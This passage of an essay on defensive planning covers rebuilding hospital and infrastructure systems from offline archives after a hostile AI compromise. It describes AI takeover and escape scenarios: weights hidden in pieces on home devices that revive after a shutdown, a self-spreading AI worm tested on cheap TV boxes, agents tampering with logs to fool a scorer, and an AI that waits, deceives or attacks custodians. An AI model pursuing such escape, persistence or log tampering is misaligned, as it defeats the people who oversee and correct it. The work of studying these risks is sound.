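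The team then opens one copy of the archive and leaves the others sealed until systems built from that copy have run for some weeks without trouble. This is because a compromised drive could ruin every disc put into it.

Logs from the old machines may help the team choose how old a copy to restore. A sudden change in the data can show that the attack had begun by a certain date, which rules out later copies. But a clean log proves little, because the AI may have altered it. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs, although to fool an automated scorer rather than people. If the AI could have edited the only available logs, an older copy is safer.

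Next, the team starts a stored workstation from a write-once disc, with the workstation's own disk unplugged. A keyboard borrowed from an office could let the intruder back in, because keyboards contain firmware too. The team can now check the discs against the printed root on two unrelated machines. If the results differ, the team has to stop, which will be hard with patients waiting.

### Building and patching a separate network

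The team uses the first machine to install the others, and connects them only to one another. Together they form an *isolated recovery environment*, where people restore and check systems before reconnecting them. Perry and colleagues say it may have to duplicate an organisation's entire infrastructure, or at least the key parts. The program that restores the backups should also come from the archive, because an altered one could put an implant into every system it restores.

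Every account needs a new password, starting with the administrators'. Some directories keep a scrambled history of old passwords, and an attacker who unscrambles "password2019" and "password2020" can guess the next one. The team can prevent this by choosing the new passwords with dice.

The restored programs lack any fixes made since the custodians copied them. AND Magazine relays news reports that AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites, and that US agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take the affected systems offline. If a hospital restored an old copy of PHP and went straight back online, the AI or ordinary criminals might attack it within hours.

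Fixes have to come from outside the room, and bringing them in gives an intruder the same kind of opening that Stuxnet used. The team can reduce the risk by accepting fixes only as source code, on discs that never leave the room again. Two people read each fix before anyone compiles it with the archived compiler, though they could still miss a small hostile change.

The team should restore the hospital's records as plain data, without any programs, scripts or macros. Allergies, for example, could go in a table with columns for patient number, drug and date. A small program on a separate machine reads the old records and copies across only the entries that fit this format. The team wipes that machine before the next batch, in case an old file contained an attack on the program that read it.

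This keeps hostile programs out, but the records may still be false. Perry and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes two cents from every payment, which leaves a database full of entries that look normal. An AI could similarly have deleted penicillin allergies from patients' records. Staff would need to compare a sample of the records with paper notes and, for a while, ask patients about their allergies again.

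The team should reconnect the restored machines last, and in stages. The machines might first serve one ward, then the whole hospital, then other restored hospitals over a dedicated cable. At each stage, somebody monitors the traffic for a week or two from a machine that can receive data but not send it. The AI could return through the first unrestored computer that anyone connects, so the team keeps a second set of restored machines that it never connects to anything. If the connected set is compromised, people can switch to the second set without reopening the archive.

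### Copies of the AI that wait for the shutdown to end

A hospital hit by ransomware can buy clean machines and download patches from suppliers that the gang never touched. The gang also wants to get paid and move on. A hostile AI might attack the hospital every time its systems came back online, and it might be hiding on devices that nobody thought to check.

In Gruetzemacher's scenario, the AI's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are hidden in pieces on people's home devices. The program that watches for the end of the shutdown has the login details for those devices, and it starts the reassembled AI with instructions the AI wrote for itself beforehand. Gruetzemacher accepts that the revived AI might run very slowly, but it would have learned from its failed attempt.

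Anthropic tested parts of this idea in *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating Without Access to a Datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026. Researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one AI model across all of them, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, the boxes would take about an hour to write a 1,000-word plan.

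The researchers also released an AI worm into a sealed network of eight simulated devices. When the model GLM-5.2 ran the worm, it reached all eight in four of five trials, but the researchers had made the hacking easy by leaving the devices without passwords. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) notes that a real worm would still need a way into each device, permission to run there and enough computing power. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a complete worm of this kind outside the laboratory, but expects small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly treats a full escape as hypothetical, although AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other people's computers.

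Vulnerable devices are easy to find. Scripps News reports that an ordinary criminal network called Kimwolf infected more than 2 million, mostly TV boxes like the ones Anthropic bought. Anthropic expects infections by an AI worm to double in a matter of days. If one infected box survived a shutdown and infections doubled every three days, the worm would reach 2 million devices in about nine weeks.

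Storing a large AI on such devices would be easier than running it. Suppose its weights take up a terabyte and each of 2 million devices holds a one-gigabyte piece. With error-correcting data like Piql's, roughly any 1,000 surviving pieces would be enough to rebuild the weights, so people would have to clean or destroy more than 99.95% of the devices to prevent it. Many can't be cleaned. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another.

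444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that people should also prepare for a world that can no longer get rid of AI worms. In that world, the last stage of reconnection might never come. Gruetzemacher considers restoring the power while leaving networks and home devices disconnected indefinitely. He expects the AI would stay quiet in the meantime, which would make it very tempting to reconnect everything. People could use an archive to build a more bearable version, in which restored hospitals, power stations and banks share a network with its own cables.

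### Safe mode

Gruetzemacher wants all systems, not only data centres, to restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" after an incident, but doesn't say how it would work. In one possible design, each server would start from a write-once disc supplied by an archive, with its network connection off, and engineers could examine its drives without running anything on them.

This design fails if the AI has altered the firmware, which runs before the software on the disc. Some computers can detect altered software as they start. Perry and colleagues say that restarting a Chromebook, a laptop that checks its software in this way, is enough to return it to a known-good state. This is true only if the chip that begins the check is clean and nobody has stolen the maker's signing key.

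Engineers would also struggle to verify that the threat was gone, because an encrypted piece of an AI looks like any other encrypted file. Safe mode would be more useful for sorting servers into those that engineers can wipe and those that need new parts. This is harder because data centres house many customers' systems. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends that operators develop ways to act against one customer's AI without turning off the whole building.

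### Whether people could patch without AI

Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades, which supports their argument.

Programmers in an isolated room could still apply existing fixes. If there were 3,000 fixes and two people had to read each one, twenty reviewers each reading ten a day would finish in 30 working days. But the programmers could not find unknown flaws as fast as the AI could.

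The custodians could make up for some of this by running less software. A records server that accepts one kind of request over one cable exposes far fewer flaws to an attacker than a normal office network. They could also archive an AI model from before the cut-off date, with a computer powerful enough to run it offline, and use it to look for mistakes in the code. The archived model would probably be weaker than the hostile AI, and people would have to judge its suggestions.

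A more drastic proposal, which Gruetzemacher takes from Vermeer, is a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy the hostile one. He warns that it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Letting it into a newly rebuilt, clean network would be a big risk.

Without using AI, defenders could probably patch enough software to run a small closed network safely. They seem much less likely to be able to patch enough to rejoin the open internet while the hostile AI is still on it.

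### Five premises behind an archive

The argument for preparing an archive depends on five assumptions. The table gives a judgement on each assumption in the three cases, which range from a compromise of one organisation to a worldwide compromise.

| Premise | One organisation | One country | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean date exists | Holds | Holds | Holds, but the date may be years back |
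| Some copies stay out of reach | Holds for offline copies, and suppliers have more | Holds for offline copies and many abroad | Holds only for offline copies |
| People can check the copies and run them | Holds | Holds if clean machines can come from abroad | Holds only with stored machines and trained people |
| The rebuilt systems survive reconnection | Usually holds | Holds if people can filter foreign connections | Doubtful, except on closed networks |
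| Enough people and institutions remain | Holds | Probably holds | Depends on the AI and on how long the shutdown lasts |

The assumption that a clean date exists is safer than it looks, because no AI could have tampered with software before it existed. GitHub's film archive would be enough for recovering from any AI built since 2020, if people could accept code that old.

The weakest premise in the case for recovering from a worldwide compromise is that restored machines can safely reconnect. Maersk and Hugging Face could both go back online because the rest of the internet was no more dangerous than before. After a worldwide compromise, the restored machines would be a small minority, and most others would still be compromised. If people can't remove the AI, restored machines could safely connect only to each other, on closed networks. An archive would then restore essential services but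 not the world's economy as it was.

For the last premise to hold, people must survive, and somebody must run the power stations, pay the engineers and have the authority to decide which hospital comes first. Frightened people could also do damage themselves. Smith and colleagues report that some participants in RAND's exercise thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

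A very capable AI could make several of the five premises fail at once, so they are not independent. If they were, and each had an 80% chance of holding in the worldwide case, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

### Whether anyone would be left to rebuild

This dependence leads to a serious objection, which is that the archive is useful only against an AI within a narrow range of ability. An AI that could alter most of the world's machines without discovery would be very skilled at planning, deception and attacking computers. It would foresee that people might turn everything off and rebuild, and would wait until it could stop them, perhaps with a weapon or by controlling the people who hold the keys. A weaker AI would leave plenty of clean machines, so nobody would need the archive. On this view, it would be a strange coincidence if the first hostile AI fell between the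 two.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many writers consider such an AI unmanageable. He argues that people can widen the range of AIs they could manage by closing off the easiest ways for an AI to win, for instance by regulating equipment that could make engineered diseases. It is unknown whether that would stop a far more intelligent adversary.

A better reply is that an AI may not need great intelligence to spread widely. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of modestly capable AI agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices and are collectively very hard to remove. Such a swarm could make most connected machines untrustworthy even if it could not build a weapon or manipulate a government. Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes makes this scenario look more plausible than it did a year ago, and an archive would help most in this kind of worldwide compromise. The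 objection is still strong if the threat is a single, patient and highly capable AI.

### Spending on prevention instead

Others might accept that an archive could work but still prefer to spend the money on prevention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, proposes limiting where people deploy an AI, what it can affect and what permissions it has. Prevention helps even against an AI that would win outright, whereas an archive would be useless. It also avoids the shutdown, which could kill many people even if the rebuild went perfectly. Prevention and archiving need the same scarce security engineers.

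These are good reasons to spend more on prevention than on archives, but not to leave archives unfunded. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster times the harm it does, so cutting the harm by a tenth is worth as much as cutting the probability by a tenth. Which is cheaper depends on what people have already done. Companies and governments already pay for a lot of prevention, while the 100 workstations in a seed reserve would cost about $80,000.

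Jackson argues that "prevention alone is not enough" because some AI accidents are inevitable. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson therefore wants operators of essential services to keep a way of running without AI, in case their AI systems become untrustworthy, though he admits these fallbacks cost money to maintain. He sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so his argument supports archives for smaller incidents better than for a worldwide one.

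An archive would be useful in many of those smaller incidents. A hospital with offline discs, spare machines and a rehearsed plan can recover from ransomware, a faulty update or a fire like the one in Daejeon. It can also start restoring its systems before it knows who attacked it. Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, but restoring a clean system makes sense in every case. For most organisations, these ordinary uses would probably justify the cost even if no hostile AI ever appeared.

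### Readiness to order a shutdown

An archive might also help people stop an AI sooner. Gruetzemacher proposes that leaders order a shutdown once an incident is doing about as much damage as the shutdown would. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion a day and recovery takes 100 days. Leaders would then wait until the damage reached about $1 trillion, or about $600 billion if an archive cut the recovery to 60 days.

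Real leaders would not have such exact figures. In RAND's exercise, participants were unsure what side effects their emergency measures would have and asked for more analysis. A tested archive would give leaders at least one figure, the time it takes to restore a hospital or a bank. But clean software doesn't supply food or water, so it would remove only part of the reason to hesitate. Leaders might also put too much faith in an untested archive and order a shutdown that people couldn't recover from.

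### Whether an archive could deter an AI

Gruetzemacher also claims that preparation could deter a hostile AI. An AI planning a takeover would have to account for people who could shut down its infrastructure and survive, which would complicate its plan and make success less certain. The threat of a shutdown has to be credible, and he thinks unprepared leaders may be unlikely to carry out one that would ruin their own country.

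The claim holds only if the AI weighs the long-term consequences of its actions. The AI agents behind the incidents of 2026 don't seem to have done so, and a swarm of simple agents may have no overall plan to abandon.

Even an AI that plans carefully might not hold back. Gruetzemacher himself notes that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take significant risks, because it loses its chance if it waits. Another AI might respond to the archive by hiding longer, until its changes were in every recent copy, or by attacking the custodians first.

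Deterrence also requires the AI to know that the archive exists, and evidence that the archive would work may also help the AI plan an attack. Custodians could publish the results of their rebuild drills without revealing every site. But nobody has evidence that an AI has ever abandoned a plan because people were prepared to recover from it, so custodians shouldn't accept a less secure archive for the sake of deterrence.
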